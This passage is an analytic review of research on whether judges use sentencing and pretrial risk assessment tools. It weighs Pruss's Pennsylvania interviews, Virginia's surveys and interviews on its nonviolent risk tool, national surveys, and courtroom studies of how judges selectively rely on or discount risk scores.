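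### What saturation can establish

Pruss kept recruiting judges until she reached saturation, the point at which further interviews bring nothing new on a question. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, repeat an old complaint that researchers mostly just declare saturation. Pruss gives a little more detail. In Philadelphia and Allegheny she noticed answers repeating by her third interview. She then went on to smaller counties, where politics and habits in ordering reports were different. She expected use of the tool to differ there too, but found that it did not.

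Pruss's choice of counties matters more than the number of interviews. She takes her idea of saturation from Small (2009). *How many cases do I need?* argues that a researcher with a few dozen interviews should treat each one as a case that tests what the researcher learned from the earlier ones, not treat them all as a small opinion poll. Pruss ran such a test by moving to counties where she expected judges to behave differently, but they didn't. This is decent evidence that non-use didn't depend on local politics or on how often a judge ordered reports.

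Pruss claims saturation only on whether judges used the tool. She found a wide range of answers about their reasons, knowledge and attitudes, so her list of those may be incomplete. Guest and colleagues describe an earlier study of 60 interviews in which 92 percent of the themes had appeared by the twelfth, and another in which fewer than 16 interviews were enough at a single site but finding themes that ran across sites took 20 to 40. Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties. In *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024) examined five studies of patients and health care providers and found that 90 percent of the codes had appeared after 15 to 23 interviews, while the last few appeared only near the end of each study. Pruss's questions were loosely structured and the judges knew little about the topic, and Squire and colleagues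 say that researchers may need more interviews under either condition.

Interviews with only 15 judges could easily miss a minority view. If one judge in ten found the note valuable for some unusual reason, the chance that 15 randomly chosen judges would include none of them is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 percent. Guest and colleagues cite a calculation that a researcher would need 29 randomly chosen people to have an 80 percent chance of including at least two from a group that makes up a tenth of the population.

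### How much two out of fifteen can tell

Two of 15 is 13 percent, and it is tempting to conclude that about 13 percent of Pennsylvania's judges consult the tool. Even a random sample of 15 could not support such a precise claim. Let p be the share of all judges who regularly consult the tool. The chance that a random group of 15 would include no more than two of them is:

(1 − p)¹⁵ + 15p(1 − p)¹⁴ + 105p²(1 − p)¹³

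The three terms are the chances of finding none, one and two. When p is 40 percent, they add up to about 2.5 percent, so a result as low as Pruss's would be rare. When p is a little under 2 percent, the chance of finding two or more is also 2.5 percent. These two values of p are the limits of an exact 95 percent confidence interval, which runs from about 2 to 40 percent.

If the judges had been a random sample, the interviews would be strong evidence that most judges did not regularly consult the tool, but they could not show whether nearly all judges ignored it or a third of them read it. None of the 15 judges described the tool changing a decision on a report, and the same method gives a somewhat tighter upper limit, about 22 percent, for the share of judges who could describe such a change.

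But the sample was not random, so the interval cannot be taken at face value. Pruss did not interview 71 of the 86 judges she approached. If none of those 71 consulted the tool, the share among all 86 would be 2 percent; if all of them did, it would be 85 percent. The second figure is implausible, but ruling it out requires information about the judges who did not take part. Small advises researchers to leave percentages out of studies like this one and to run a survey if they want a percentage. He calculates that estimating the share of yes answers to one yes-or-no question to within five percentage points, in a population of only 1,000, takes 278 randomly chosen respondents.

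### Who agreed to talk

Pruss thinks her sample overrepresents judges who are unusually interested in risk tools. Such judges are more likely to agree to an interview about them, and they probably refer the researcher to colleagues like themselves. She argues that if even these judges ignored the tool, others presumably did too.

The interviewed judges probably included a larger share of the tool's users and supporters than Pennsylvania judges as a whole. Some judges declined an interview because they said they didn't know the tool, which is direct evidence that those who refused included non-users. Four committed supporters of risk tools among 15 judges also seems high, though nobody knows how many there are in the state. The opposite bias is possible, since a judge annoyed by the tool might welcome the chance to complain, while one who glanced at the note each week and found it mildly useful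 might see nothing to discuss. Several of the 15 did have strong opinions, but many knew so little about the tool that they are unlikely to have volunteered in order to complain about it.

Snowball recruitment is another limitation. Judges who know each other may share habits or have heard the same dismissive remarks, so two interviews in one courthouse may not be independent observations. Pruss does not say how many of her 15 interviewees came through referrals. Small defends the method by arguing that random invitations also select people, because only the willing accept, and that people more readily agree to talk when a friend vouches for the researcher. Because so many judges declined, random invitations would have left Pruss with much the same uncertainty about who was missing.

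### Taking judges at their word

Pruss interviewed judges about what they did with the guideline form but did not watch them at work. *Talk Is Cheap*, an article on research methods, warns that people's statements are often a poor guide to their behavior and that researchers who rely on interviews tend to forget this.

However, researchers had little alternative to asking judges. Small and Cook (2021), in *Using Interviews to Understand Why*, point out that an observer can see that someone did not act but cannot see whether the person decided against it. They also note that people asked for their reasons may lie, misremember, give a reason because it sounds reasonable, mention only one of several motives, or describe as a decision something they never thought about.

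The last of these problems is the most serious here. A judge who signs a form without noticing a small text box hasn't decided anything about it. If asked why they don't use the tool, that judge may still give a reason, such as that it can't account for the whole person, and may sincerely believe it. The judges' answers are therefore more reliable about whether they used the tool than about why they didn't.

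The judges' admissions of non-use are fairly credible because they were embarrassing. Under the regulations, courts "shall use" the tool, and several judges were ashamed to be on record as not knowing about it. A judge who wanted to make a good impression would have claimed to use it more, so the count of two who said they consulted it could be too high. Judges who are proud of their independence are tempted instead to deny that a formula influences them, but that could not explain why so many were unable to find the note.

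Other evidence supports the judges' accounts. The probation officer who had feared a surge in new reports would have noticed one, and the Commission's figures showed no such change in how often judges ordered reports. The note could still have had a subtler influence if a judge saw it, guessed that the defendant was dangerous and gave a harsher sentence without ordering a report. The judge might not remember doing so, and interviews are a poor way to detect it.

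### The interviewer's own position

Pruss states in the paper that she regularly contributes to campaigns against the use of surveillance and prison technology in her community and has attended rallies organized by the consultants' group, which had testified against Pennsylvania's tool in 2019. According to her George Mason University staff profile, *Dasha Pruss*, she also helped organize efforts to ban facial recognition and predictive policing in Pittsburgh. She ends the study by arguing that risk tools should be abolished, partly on the ground that they consume resources and change little.

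A critic could reasonably worry that she heard what suited this argument, because she chose the topics, conducted the interviews and coded them herself. She does not mention a second coder, who could have shown whether another reader, working independently, found the same things in the transcripts. Outsiders cannot check the transcripts because she promised the judges anonymity.

She responds by declaring her position and pointing to her safeguards, including the member checks, the other sources and the search for contrary evidence. The published interview guide is also reasonably fair. Under the guide, the interviewer asks for examples in which the tool changed a sentence and examples in which it had no effect, and asks whether the tool might affect racial disparities only if the judge has already mentioned such disparities. She also reports opinions that do not help her cause, such as one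 judge's claim that critics had distorted the evidence on racism.

She also doesn't seem to have set out to find non-use. *Algorithmic Fairness in Practice* (Pruss, 2022), her abstract for a conference that June, described interviews with "20 judges who use" the tool's recommendations and stressed the danger that judges would disregard risk scores along racial lines. The published study has 15 judges, almost none of whom used the tool. An opponent of risk tools might have found it more useful to show that this one was making sentences harsher or less equal. Her politics probably influenced her policy conclusions more than her count of judges who read the note, because that count depends on simple questions with fairly plain answers.

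### Five counties in the tool's first years

The study covers five of Pennsylvania's 67 counties, and nine of the 15 judges came from the two largest, Philadelphia and Allegheny. Pruss calls the other three, Dauphin, Delaware and York, smaller counties, but they are small only compared with those two. Dauphin contains the state capital, and Delaware County borders Philadelphia. The study includes no rural court, where a judge may handle fewer cases and know the probation officers personally.

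She replies that she heard the same thing in every county, though the counties differed in size, politics and the use of reports. This is some evidence that non-use was widespread, but it is weak evidence about any one of the smaller counties, where she interviewed two judges each, one of whom may have recommended the other.

Pruss does not date the interviews, but they must have taken place within about three years of the tool's introduction. Judges who missed the early training may since have learned about the note. That would remove one of the obstacles Pruss found, but it would not make judges keener on the reports that the note recommends.

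## Surveys and interviews of judges in Virginia and elsewhere

Virginia's judges had been working with their risk tool for 15 years when three researchers mailed them a questionnaire in November 2017. When Pruss interviewed Pennsylvania's judges, they had been working with theirs for about three years at most. Virginia's tool also recommends a lighter sentence for people with low scores, while Pennsylvania's gave judges only a note. In 2016 Hyatt and Chanenson quoted a description of risk assessment in Virginia as "ingrained". If judges ignore risk tools mainly because the tools are new or vague, Virginia's judges should ignore theirs much less.

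Most judges who answered the questionnaire said they at least usually considered the tool. But when the same researchers and a colleague interviewed 24 judges, some did not know what the tool was for.

### How Virginia's tool works

The Nonviolent Risk Assessment (NVRA) began as a way to free up prison space. In 1994 Virginia's legislature abolished parole and set longer prison stays for violent crimes. To offset the cost, it told the new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission to study whether a risk tool could pick out, for alternative sentences, the lowest-risk 25 percent of drug and property offenders who would otherwise be incarcerated. According to the commission's *2025 Annual Report*, it had a tool by 1996 and began piloting it in some courts in 1997. Courts across the state have used the tool in felony drug, fraud and larceny (theft) cases since July 2002.

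The first version used eleven factors that predicted a new felony conviction among people sentenced in 1991. After a second study of reoffending, the commission replaced it in 2013 with two shorter versions, one for drug offenders and one for larceny and fraud offenders, because separate formulas predicted better than a common one. Both versions use the person's age at the time of the offence, gender, prior adult felony convictions and prior adult incarcerations. The larceny and fraud version adds whether the person was under legal restraint, such as probation, at the time of the offence. The drug version instead adds any juvenile adjudication and any arrest or confinement in the 12 months before the offence.

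The formula no longer includes employment and marital status, though an article from Duke University's Wilson Center, which one of the researchers directs, still listed them years later. The larceny and fraud version may change again, since the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission (2025) put a proposed new version on its September meeting agenda.

Each version has a single cutoff. The tool recommends an alternative sentence for offenders who score below it, and for the others the prison or jail term in the guidelines stands. The commission checked its revised versions by counting how many people had a new felony conviction within three years of release. Among drug offenders, 12 percent of the low-risk group did, compared with 44 percent of the rest. For property offenders, *Assessing Risk* reports 19 and 38 percent, so the tool separates the two groups less sharply.

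The NVRA applies only to people for whom the guidelines already recommend incarceration. It also excludes anyone with a current or past violent felony conviction, anyone who distributed an ounce or more of cocaine, and anyone facing a mandatory minimum term. These rules left only 40 percent of nonviolent offenders eligible in the year to June 2025. The NVRA can only make a recommendation more lenient, although Virginia has a separate tool for sex offenders that can raise the top of the recommended range.

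A judge would expect to find most of the facts the formula uses in the offender's file anyway. The tool adds a tested way of weighing them, but a judge who trusts their own way has little interest in it.

### Two recommendations on the same form

For an offender who scores below the cutoff, the ordinary guidelines recommend incarceration and the NVRA recommends an alternative. If the judge imposes either sentence, the commission counts it as agreement with the guidelines.

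Virginia's judges don't have to explain why they imprison someone with a low risk score, as long as the sentence is within the guidelines range. Suppose the guidelines recommend one to two years in prison for a woman convicted of larceny, and she has a low score. The judge can impose 18 months or put her on probation without departing from the guidelines, and has to give written reasons only for a sentence outside both options, such as five years. If her score had been above the cutoff, probation would have been a departure and the judge would have had to explain it.

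The official agreement rate is almost useless for studying non-use, because a judge who never looked at the NVRA and always stayed within the ordinary guidelines range would have an agreement rate of 100 percent. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission found that in fiscal year 2025 judges agreed with the guidelines in 88 percent of the 4,225 cases with a completed NVRA. Judges imposed a sentence in the ordinary range in 64 percent of the cases and an alternative that the tool had recommended in 24 percent.

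Some judges may have avoided alternatives because they mistakenly thought they would have to explain them. Amin's *Virginia Sentencing Commission References Wilson Center Work, UVA Colleagues in Annual Report* describes the commission's response to the 2017 questionnaire. The commission wrote of judges' "misconceptions" about the tool, which by then had been in use statewide for at least 16 years, and proposed adding a sentence to the guidelines' cover sheet saying that a recommended alternative is not a departure.

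### What 85 judges reported

John Monahan, Anne Metz and Brandon Garrett sent their questionnaire to all 161 of Virginia's circuit judges, who handle the state's felony cases. The anonymous questionnaire had eight questions and a space for comments, and the state's chief justice supported it. By January 2018, 85 judges (52.8 percent) had replied, which the researchers believed to be the highest response rate for any statewide survey of judges.

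| Question | Answer | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Should sentences for drug and property offenders reflect the risk of a new crime, as well as the seriousness of this one? | Yes | 8 in 10 |
| How familiar are you with the NVRA? | Familiar or very familiar | 8 in 10 |
| How often do you consider its results? | Always or almost always | Half |
| | Usually | A third |
| What do you rely on? | The NVRA and judicial experience equally | Half |
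| | Mainly judicial experience | A third |
| How good are local alternatives, such as drug programs? | Less than adequate | 7 in 10 |
| | Virtually non-existent | 1 in 20 |
| Would more of them change your sentencing? | Yes | Three-quarters |
| If judges had to give written reasons for refusing a recommended alternative, would they impose more alternatives? | Yes | 6 in 10 |
| Do you favor such a rule? | Yes | A third |

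The survey's high response rate makes it much better evidence about judges in general than a handful of interviews. The share of all 161 judges who were familiar with the NVRA could range from about 42 percent, if none of the 76 who didn't reply were familiar with it, to 89 percent, if all of them were. That range is far narrower than the one Pruss's interviews allow.

The answers on reliance are harder to interpret. A judge has to choose between the tool and experience only when they point to different sentences, and an answer of "equally" doesn't show which one the judge then follows. Based on the figures, at most about a sixth of the judges could have relied mainly on the tool.

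The judges' written comments varied widely. One judge wrote, "The [risk] assessment is useful. The problem is the lack of useful alternatives." Another approved of the tool because courts used it only to reduce recommended incarceration. A third paid "very little attention" to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." *Assessing Risk* reports that 12 percent of judges were uncomfortable with using risk assessment at sentencing or preferred to rely on their own judgment.

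### Scarce programs and unwanted paperwork

The judges said they did not follow the tool mainly because they had nowhere to send people. One wrote that several counties in the circuit had no inpatient treatment, and another wrote that it took 13 weeks to get a first mental health appointment. A judge who believed a low score and wanted to follow the recommendation could therefore still choose jail.

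Virginia's sentencing records partly support this explanation, since they show more alternatives to jail where treatment is easier to get. But the explanation is also comfortable for judges, because it places the responsibility on whoever funds the programs. Garrett told Amin that many low-risk people don't need a place in a treatment program and could be released. A judge in a county without a drug program also still has several other options. In the 2025 fiscal year, only 28 percent of the people who received a recommended alternative got substance abuse treatment as part of it. About half got supervised probation, and a third got a term in a local jail instead of the prison term in the guidelines.

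Six in ten judges thought that requiring written reasons would lead judges to impose more alternatives, but two-thirds opposed the requirement. At least a quarter therefore opposed it even though they expected it to increase the use of alternatives.

The judges' stated objection to writing down their reasons for refusing alternatives was the time it would take. One judge estimated three to ten minutes per sentencing, and another complained that explaining departures from the guidelines was already a burden. These concerns are reasonable when court schedules are crowded. But judges who thought a few minutes of writing would change their colleagues' sentences presumably doubted that those colleagues had strong reasons for refusing alternatives. Or they may have expected colleagues to impose alternatives just to avoid the paperwork, in which case the rule would raise the adherence rate without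 making anyone think harder about risk.

### Judges who did not know the tool's purpose

The questionnaire came with a postcard that judges could mail back separately if they were willing to be interviewed. In *Risk and Resources*, Metz, Monahan and colleagues (2019) report on semi-structured interviews with 24 judges. The researchers drew themes from the answers instead of starting with a fixed list, and found seven that accounted for differences in how judges used risk information. They describe influences including the availability of local programs, the role of prosecutors, and the judge's willingness to accept or reject a negotiated plea.

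They also found that judges' knowledge of the tool varied widely. Some knew the tool and welcomed it, while others did not know what it did or what research it was based on. This is more surprising than the ignorance Pruss found in Pennsylvania, because the tool had long been part of Virginia's guidelines and all the judges had recently received a questionnaire about it.

Judges could sign the sentencing forms for years without learning how the NVRA works, which probably helps explain their unfamiliarity with it. Virginia law leaves the scoring to prosecutors and probation officers, and the commission designs its training seminars mainly for them. Its three-hour course for new circuit judges has to cover the whole guidelines system. Judges can even have their staff fill in the page that records the sentence, as long as the judge reviews and signs it.

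The effect on sentences depends on what a judge doesn't know. A judge who has never heard of the studies behind the tool can still read "recommended for alternative" and act on it. But a judge who doesn't know the tool's purpose may not realize that the recommendation concerns the risk of reoffending, or may mistake it for part of the ordinary guidelines, and so probably can't use it as the legislature intended.

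### Plea agreements and the lawyers who make them

A judge may also have little to decide when a plea agreement includes a sentence, because the judge can only accept or reject it. About 90 percent of Virginia's guidelines cases in fiscal year 2025 ended in guilty or similar pleas, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, though not all of these came with an agreed sentence.

Some judges whom Metz and colleagues interviewed were more willing than others to reject plea agreements. For a judge who routinely accepts them, a low NVRA score comes too late to affect the sentence. If the lawyers agree on ten months in jail and the tool recommends an alternative, the judge could reject the deal, but that would reopen a case both sides considered finished. If the judge accepts it, the record shows a low-risk person jailed against the tool's recommendation, even though the judge may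 have had no objection to the tool.

The NVRA could still have influenced the case earlier, if the lawyers considered the score in plea bargaining. The same researchers surveyed 70 people and found a statistically significant difference between prosecutors' and defense attorneys' views on the role of reoffending risk, both at sentencing hearings and in plea bargaining. They then interviewed 30 prosecutors and defense attorneys to find out why.

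Part of the explanation was that prosecutors considered the general public their client, while defense attorneys considered the defendant theirs. Prosecutors were also more likely to believe that past behavior strongly predicts future behavior. This might have made them favor the NVRA, since much of its formula consists of past convictions and incarcerations. But the two groups were equally likely to consider the NVRA no more valid than their own professional intuition.

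These interviews are probably too few to show how often a score changes a plea offer, but they make a large hidden influence on bargaining less likely. A defense attorney who doubts the tool might still use a low score to argue for probation, but a prosecutor who shares those doubts would have little reason to agree.

### Surveys beyond Virginia

Surveys covering more states have reached a smaller share of judges, and most have asked about risk tools in general. In 2016 Hyatt and Chanenson published answers from 137 judges in 37 states, a sample they describe as small and unrepresentative. Of the 136 who answered the question, 57 percent believed that courts in their jurisdiction made organized use of at least one risk tool at sentencing.

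Hyatt and Chanenson also asked judges whether their colleagues considered a judge's own assessment or a risk tool more accurate. They report that 37.2 percent chose judges' own assessments, 13.9 percent said the two were equal, and under 10 percent chose the tools. These shares add up to only about 60 percent, probably because they are percentages of all 137 judges, although only 83 answered. Counts of 51, 19 and 13 fit the published figures and add up to 83. On those counts, about 61 percent of the judges who answered thought their colleagues considered judges' own assessments more accurate.

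Even so, about 89 percent of the 90 judges who answered thought risk assessment should play some part in sentencing. Those roughly 80 judges were 58 percent of the original 137, and the judges who skipped the question may well have cared less about the subject. Of the 92 judges who answered a question about the tools' effect on sentence length, 39 percent expected no meaningful effect, 38 percent expected shorter sentences and 23 percent expected longer ones.

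Jonnson and Viljoen (2020), in *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, surveyed members of two judges' associations about tools used in sentencing, particularly for adolescents. They emailed 2,450 judges and got usable answers from 170 (6.9 percent), 64 of whom worked in Michigan. Judges rated 22 statements about the tools and answered an open question about their advantages and drawbacks. The advantage they mentioned most often was that the tools provide additional information, and the most common worry was that the tools might obscure bias. In the study's experiment with a fictional adolescent, adding a tool's risk rating did not significantly change where judges wanted to place him.

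Jonnson and Viljoen also summarize two older surveys. In a Canadian one from 2005, judges rated the importance of 34 factors that often appear in pre-sentence reports. The risk of violence ranked tenth and the general risk of reoffending sixteenth, but only 21 percent of the judges wanted the reports to include the results of a standardized risk tool.

The other survey, which Shook and Sarri published in 2007, covered judges and probation officers in American juvenile courts. Forty-eight percent of the judges said they routinely used tools in deciding what to do with a young person. They rated the tools' usefulness at 3.7 out of 5 for decisions about placement after a finding of guilt, and at 3.2 for detention before trial. Yet about half of the judges and probation officers said they often overrode the tools' recommendations, especially where community and residential placements were scarce.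 Judges can use a tool routinely and still override it often, so a survey that asked only about routine use would have overstated the tools' influence.

### Why surveys and interviews give different answers

The Virginia survey and interviews conflict less than they seem to. If about one in five judges was unfamiliar with the NVRA, as the survey suggests, a random group of 24 would include about five such judges on average. The chance of it including none would be 0.8²⁴, or about half of one percent, so the researchers should have expected to interview some judges who knew little about the tool.

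The contrast with Pennsylvania is much greater. About five in six of the Virginia judges who replied said they usually or always considered their tool, while only two of Pruss's 15 Pennsylvania judges said they regularly consulted theirs. Some of that difference is probably real, because Virginia's tool is older and gives judges more to act on, but the two groups also answered different kinds of questions.

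Judges can easily say they "consider" a risk tool, because the word covers both studying the score and rethinking the sentence, and glancing at the recommendation before signing. Pruss asked for a case in which the tool had changed a sentence, but Virginia's survey had no such question. None of its eight questions tested what judges knew, so a judge who recognized the worksheet's name could honestly answer "familiar" without being able to explain the worksheet to an interviewer.

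Answers to general questions about risk assessment are even more ambiguous. Judges have always tried to guess who will reoffend, so a judge who thinks that risk should count, or that risk assessment should play "some part" in sentencing, may only be endorsing what they already do without a formula. Support can fall sharply when the question is about a standardized tool, as the Canadian survey shows.

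Judges also have reasons to overstate their use of the NVRA. Virginia law requires them to state in court that the guidelines forms have been reviewed, and they sign the forms afterward, so admitting that they never consider one of the worksheets would be embarrassing. The legislature that ordered the tool also chooses judges and votes on whether to give them another eight-year term. Such pressure produces social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

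Anonymity should have reduced that bias in the survey, and the judge who mentioned psychics was clearly not trying to impress anyone. Judges probably feel more pressure to look well informed in an interview, where the interviewer knows their name. But follow-up questions make it harder to bluff, whereas a judge can tick "usually" on a questionnaire without having to explain the answer. The difference between survey and interview results therefore probably comes more from the follow-up questions than from judges being more honest in interviews.

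Differences in who took part are unlikely to explain Virginia's results. As in Pennsylvania, the judges who volunteered for an interview were probably more interested in risk tools than their colleagues, yet some did not know what the NVRA was.

Nonresponse matters much more in the national surveys. Over 90 percent of the judges Jonnson and Viljoen invited gave no usable answers, and at least a third of Hyatt and Chanenson's judges left the later questions blank. Neither survey can be used to estimate what share of American judges support risk tools. They are more useful for identifying judges' concerns, such as bias, and for showing that a judge can approve of risk assessment in principle while trusting their own judgment more.

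## Courtroom observation and interviews at the pretrial stage

The Pennsylvania and Virginia judges told researchers how they used their risk tools, but nobody observed them doing so. Researchers have mostly observed judges handling risk scores at bail and release hearings, probably in part because these hearings are short and come one after another. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, studied four large urban courts where people said hearings took from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, and most often about five. An observer there can see a judge respond to dozens of scores in a day. A sentencing usually takes longer, and the risk score may never be mentioned aloud.

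At a pretrial hearing in these courts, a pretrial officer (a court employee who checks the defendant's background) presents the score. The prosecutor and the defense attorney then argue, and the judge gives reasons and rules. Many of the Pennsylvania judges Pruss interviewed did not know where to find their tool's result, but a judge at one of these hearings is very unlikely to be unaware of the score. Judges who don't use the score at this stage have therefore usually heard it and disregarded it.

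Risk scores also bear more directly on the judge's decision before trial, since punishment is not yet an aim. DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues (2021) note in *The Intuitive-Override Model* that pretrial decisions follow different legal rules from sentencing, and that the US Supreme Court has accepted that dangerousness and flight risk may be considered in pretrial detention. If judges disregard scores even when their decision is mainly about prediction, they probably do so at least as readily at sentencing. Evidence that judges rely on scores before trial is less applicable to sentencing, because a judge with five minutes and little information needs a shortcut more than a judge with a pre-sentence report does.

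### Early fieldwork in courts, newsrooms and a police department

In 2017, Angèle Christin, a communication scholar at Stanford, published a comparison of algorithms in criminal courts and newsrooms. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), she observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015. From 2015 she gathered information on four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France, and interviewed judges, defense attorneys, probation officers and others.

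She found that managers in both fields liked to describe their organizations as modern and data-driven, while many of the people supposed to use the data did not. Many judges and prosecutors ignored the risk tools. In some newsrooms, writers had software that counted each article's readers, and some avoided it on principle. Journalists don't have to weigh blame or protect the public, so the similarity suggests that judges' reluctance has causes beyond the law of sentencing.

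The reasons Christin heard in the courts were about reliability. Many people distrusted tools made by for-profit companies, and a former prosecutor told her that "the output is only as good as the input". That objection is reasonable, but it comes from a former prosecutor and doesn't explain what any particular judge did with a score.

*Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) compared a midsized criminal court with a large urban police department. According to Esthappan's summary of the court findings, judges in one Southern county saw risk scores as a way to oversee their discretion and take the skill out of their work, and effectively ignored them. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) cites the same research on police who disregarded predictions about where crime would occur. Some officers also interfered with the antennas on their patrol cars so that managers could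 not listen to their conversations.

The comparison with the police helps explain why judges' non-use is hard to observe. Supervisors can order patrol officers to a street corner, so an officer who objects has to actively resist, preferably without being seen. A judge can ignore an advisory score by sentencing or setting bail as usual, and that may be all an observer sees.

Court staff are in a position closer to that of the police. Esthappan cites studies, including Brayne and Christin's, in which officers adjust a tool's entries until the result fits their own view of the person. DeMichele and colleagues mention a similar finding from 2015, based on interviews and observation, that probation officers filled in the risk assessments their agencies required but rarely used the scores in supervising people. A completed form is therefore poor evidence that even the person who filled it in used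 the result.

### Judges who use some scores and not others

Esthappan found that most judges sometimes welcomed risk scores and sometimes dismissed them, although Esthappan had expected each judge to do one or the other. The study covers four counties, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West, and each used a different tool. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges then assigned to pretrial hearings in the four courts. This 44 percent is unusually good coverage for a study of judges. The interviews took place by video and lasted 52 minutes on average. Esthappan also interviewed 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders, and spent 50 hours observing the Midwestern court.

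The judges described three kinds of pressure. They had too many cases and too little time. The law required them both to impose the least restrictive conditions that would work and to protect the public. They also feared being blamed for a release that went wrong. Judges in the Southern county talked of a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that might appear in it the next day.

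How much a judge used a score depended on which of these pressures was greatest. Judge Williams, as Esthappan calls her, doubted the accuracy of her county's tool, which relied partly on what defendants said about themselves. She still found very high and very low scores useful, but not those in the middle. Judge Brown said he normally looked for the reasons behind a high score to see whether he agreed with it, but went straight to the number when he had rushed into court unprepared.

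Judge Garcia discounted both high and low scores. She thought a high score meant little for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, because it came from a long criminal record. She also thought low scores missed dangers such as extended magazines, which let a gun fire more rounds without reloading. Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes used the risk assessment as cover for setting a bond when a victim wanted the defendant locked up.

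The tools' supporters want judges to weigh the score in every case, so that similar defendants get similar treatment. A judge who chooses when to use the score, and who can use it in one case and ignore it in another five minutes later, defeats that purpose. But this isn't non-use either, because the score did affect some decisions, and it may have affected them a great deal when Judge Brown was in a hurry.

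Some of this selectivity is sensible. Suppose 20 percent of all defendants in a county are arrested again before trial. A middling score puts a defendant near 20 percent, which is roughly what a judge should assume without a score. A score that puts the defendant at 5 or 50 percent is much more informative. Judge Williams therefore loses less information than it seems by attending only to extreme scores. Judge Hall, by contrast, had apparently decided before he cited the score, and the judge in the Loomis case later described his own use of the COMPAS results in much the same way.

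Esthappan concludes that judges used scores mainly to legitimize punitive decisions. Esthappan argues that judges face political consequences for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but almost none for jailing someone who would have done no harm. A high score makes a release look more reckless, but a judge who jails a defendant despite a low score faces no criticism in the press.

This argument about incentives is persuasive, but the examples only partly support it. Judge Hall cited a score to resist a victim's demand for detention, and Judge Garcia dismissed a high score because she thought the proposed conditions were too strict. Judge Miller advised following the tool for anyone the judge was going to release without conditions, because it would be more accurate than "your gut". In the study's most vivid example of severity, Judge Garcia overrode a low score, so she was not using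 the score to justify her decision. The interviews are good evidence that judges choose when to rely on a score, but weaker evidence that these choices mostly hurt defendants. Esthappan acknowledges that the study did not systematically measure the effect on release.

*Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions* (Hartmann and Wenzelburger, 2021) examines how American criminal courts use risk scores in everyday decisions such as bail. Esthappan reports that the judges interviewed for the study also valued the scores, largely because they replaced "fundamental uncertainty" with a statistical probability. The scores probably appeal less at sentencing, where a judge may be quite certain about what the crime deserves and have little interest in a forecast of reoffending.

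### A check on intuition, or a confirmation of it

DeMichele and colleagues interviewed judges who used the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor pretrial tool. They visited three cities that had adopted it early, with populations of about 250,000, 500,000 and a million. Each visit lasted about two days, and the interviews took 45 to 90 minutes. The researchers also watched hearings, but their findings come from the interviews with judges. They do not state how many judges they interviewed, so readers can't tell how many a phrase such as "most judges" refers to.

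They interpret the interviews with the intuitive-override model of judicial decision-making, which the legal scholars Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich proposed in 2007. In this model, a judge usually reaches a view quickly by recognizing a familiar pattern. The view may be right, but it may also rest on a stereotype or an irrelevant number. The judge can then stop, think more slowly, and correct the first impression. "Override" here means that judges overrule their own intuition, not that someone overrules the tool, as it does in most writing on risk tools.

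DeMichele and colleagues suggest that a risk score could provide the interruption. A judge inclined to detain someone would see a low score, wonder why, and look at the case again. This is plausible, but they used the model only as a framework and did not test it.

The interviews suggest that judges often made their decision before considering the tool's result. Every judge saw some value in the tool, and the most enthusiastic liked having a quick summary that did not depend on sympathy. But these judges tended to recommend it for younger and less experienced colleagues. In their own cases, they saw it mostly as confirming what they had already decided. One called it "fantastic" for judges "who don't feel confident to go deeper" and saw no need to rely on it himself.

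A score can work as a check only if judges treat disagreement with it as a possible sign of their own mistake, but these judges more often thought the tool had missed something. They mentioned weapons, mental illness and frightened victims of domestic violence as reasons to depart from the score. One judge was inclined to be more lenient than the tool toward people who were repeatedly in court on public nuisance charges. They often missed court dates, so the tool scored them as high-risk and did not recommend release, which she thought counterproductive.

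The judges' objections were often reasonable, because the Public Safety Assessment does not count housing, drug use or what the victim said, and a judge may know about all of them. But a judge can nearly always find some fact the formula left out. One judge did describe questioning an intuition because of the tool. This judge said it was hard to accept releasing someone charged with a serious burglary when data from a million cases suggested there was little risk, but the remark doesn't show what the judge then did.

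The judges also wanted to know more about the tool's accuracy. One guessed that judges are right 50 percent of the time, the tool about 60 percent, and the two together about 80 percent. DeMichele and colleagues did not test these figures. The combined figure is optimistic, since combining two mediocre forecasts helps only if the judge can tell which to believe in a given case.

A larger survey by DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2019), *What Do Criminal Justice Professionals Think About Risk Assessment at Pretrial?*, had found more agreement with the tools. It covered judges, lawyers and pretrial staff in 30 jurisdictions. Esthappan reports that 63 percent of the judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79 percent said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16 percent often made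 decisions that matched the recommendations without often agreeing with the scores. Some of them may have deferred to the tool, and others may have reached the same result for their own reasons, but the survey would count both as consistent with the recommendations.

### Lawyers and competing recommendations

Studies that focus on judges' attitudes can overlook the other people in the courtroom. *Risk Roulette* (Robson, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, combines observation of pretrial hearings in New Jersey with interviews of prosecutors and defense attorneys and data from more than 560 cases. New Jersey also uses the Public Safety Assessment. State law requires the assessment but also requires judges to weigh other views of the defendant's risk, including those of the lawyers.

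Robson found that judges there receive both a risk score and a recommendation from a separate framework, and that the two can conflict. The framework takes the score into account but must recommend "No Release" for certain listed crimes, whatever the score. If a defendant with a very low score is charged with a listed crime, a judge who releases them follows the score but departs from the recommendation, and a judge who detains them does the reverse. Whether either judge has "used the tool" depends on which result the researcher compares with the ruling.

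Judges' decisions followed patterns that depended on how the score and the recommendation differed, and lawyers' arguments helped judges make sense of the difference. Some lawyers attacked the accuracy of the score or its inputs, and others argued that the court was using the tool improperly. A lawyer might defend the tool in one case and attack it in the next. The patterns were weaker in the rare cases where lawyers did not make these arguments.

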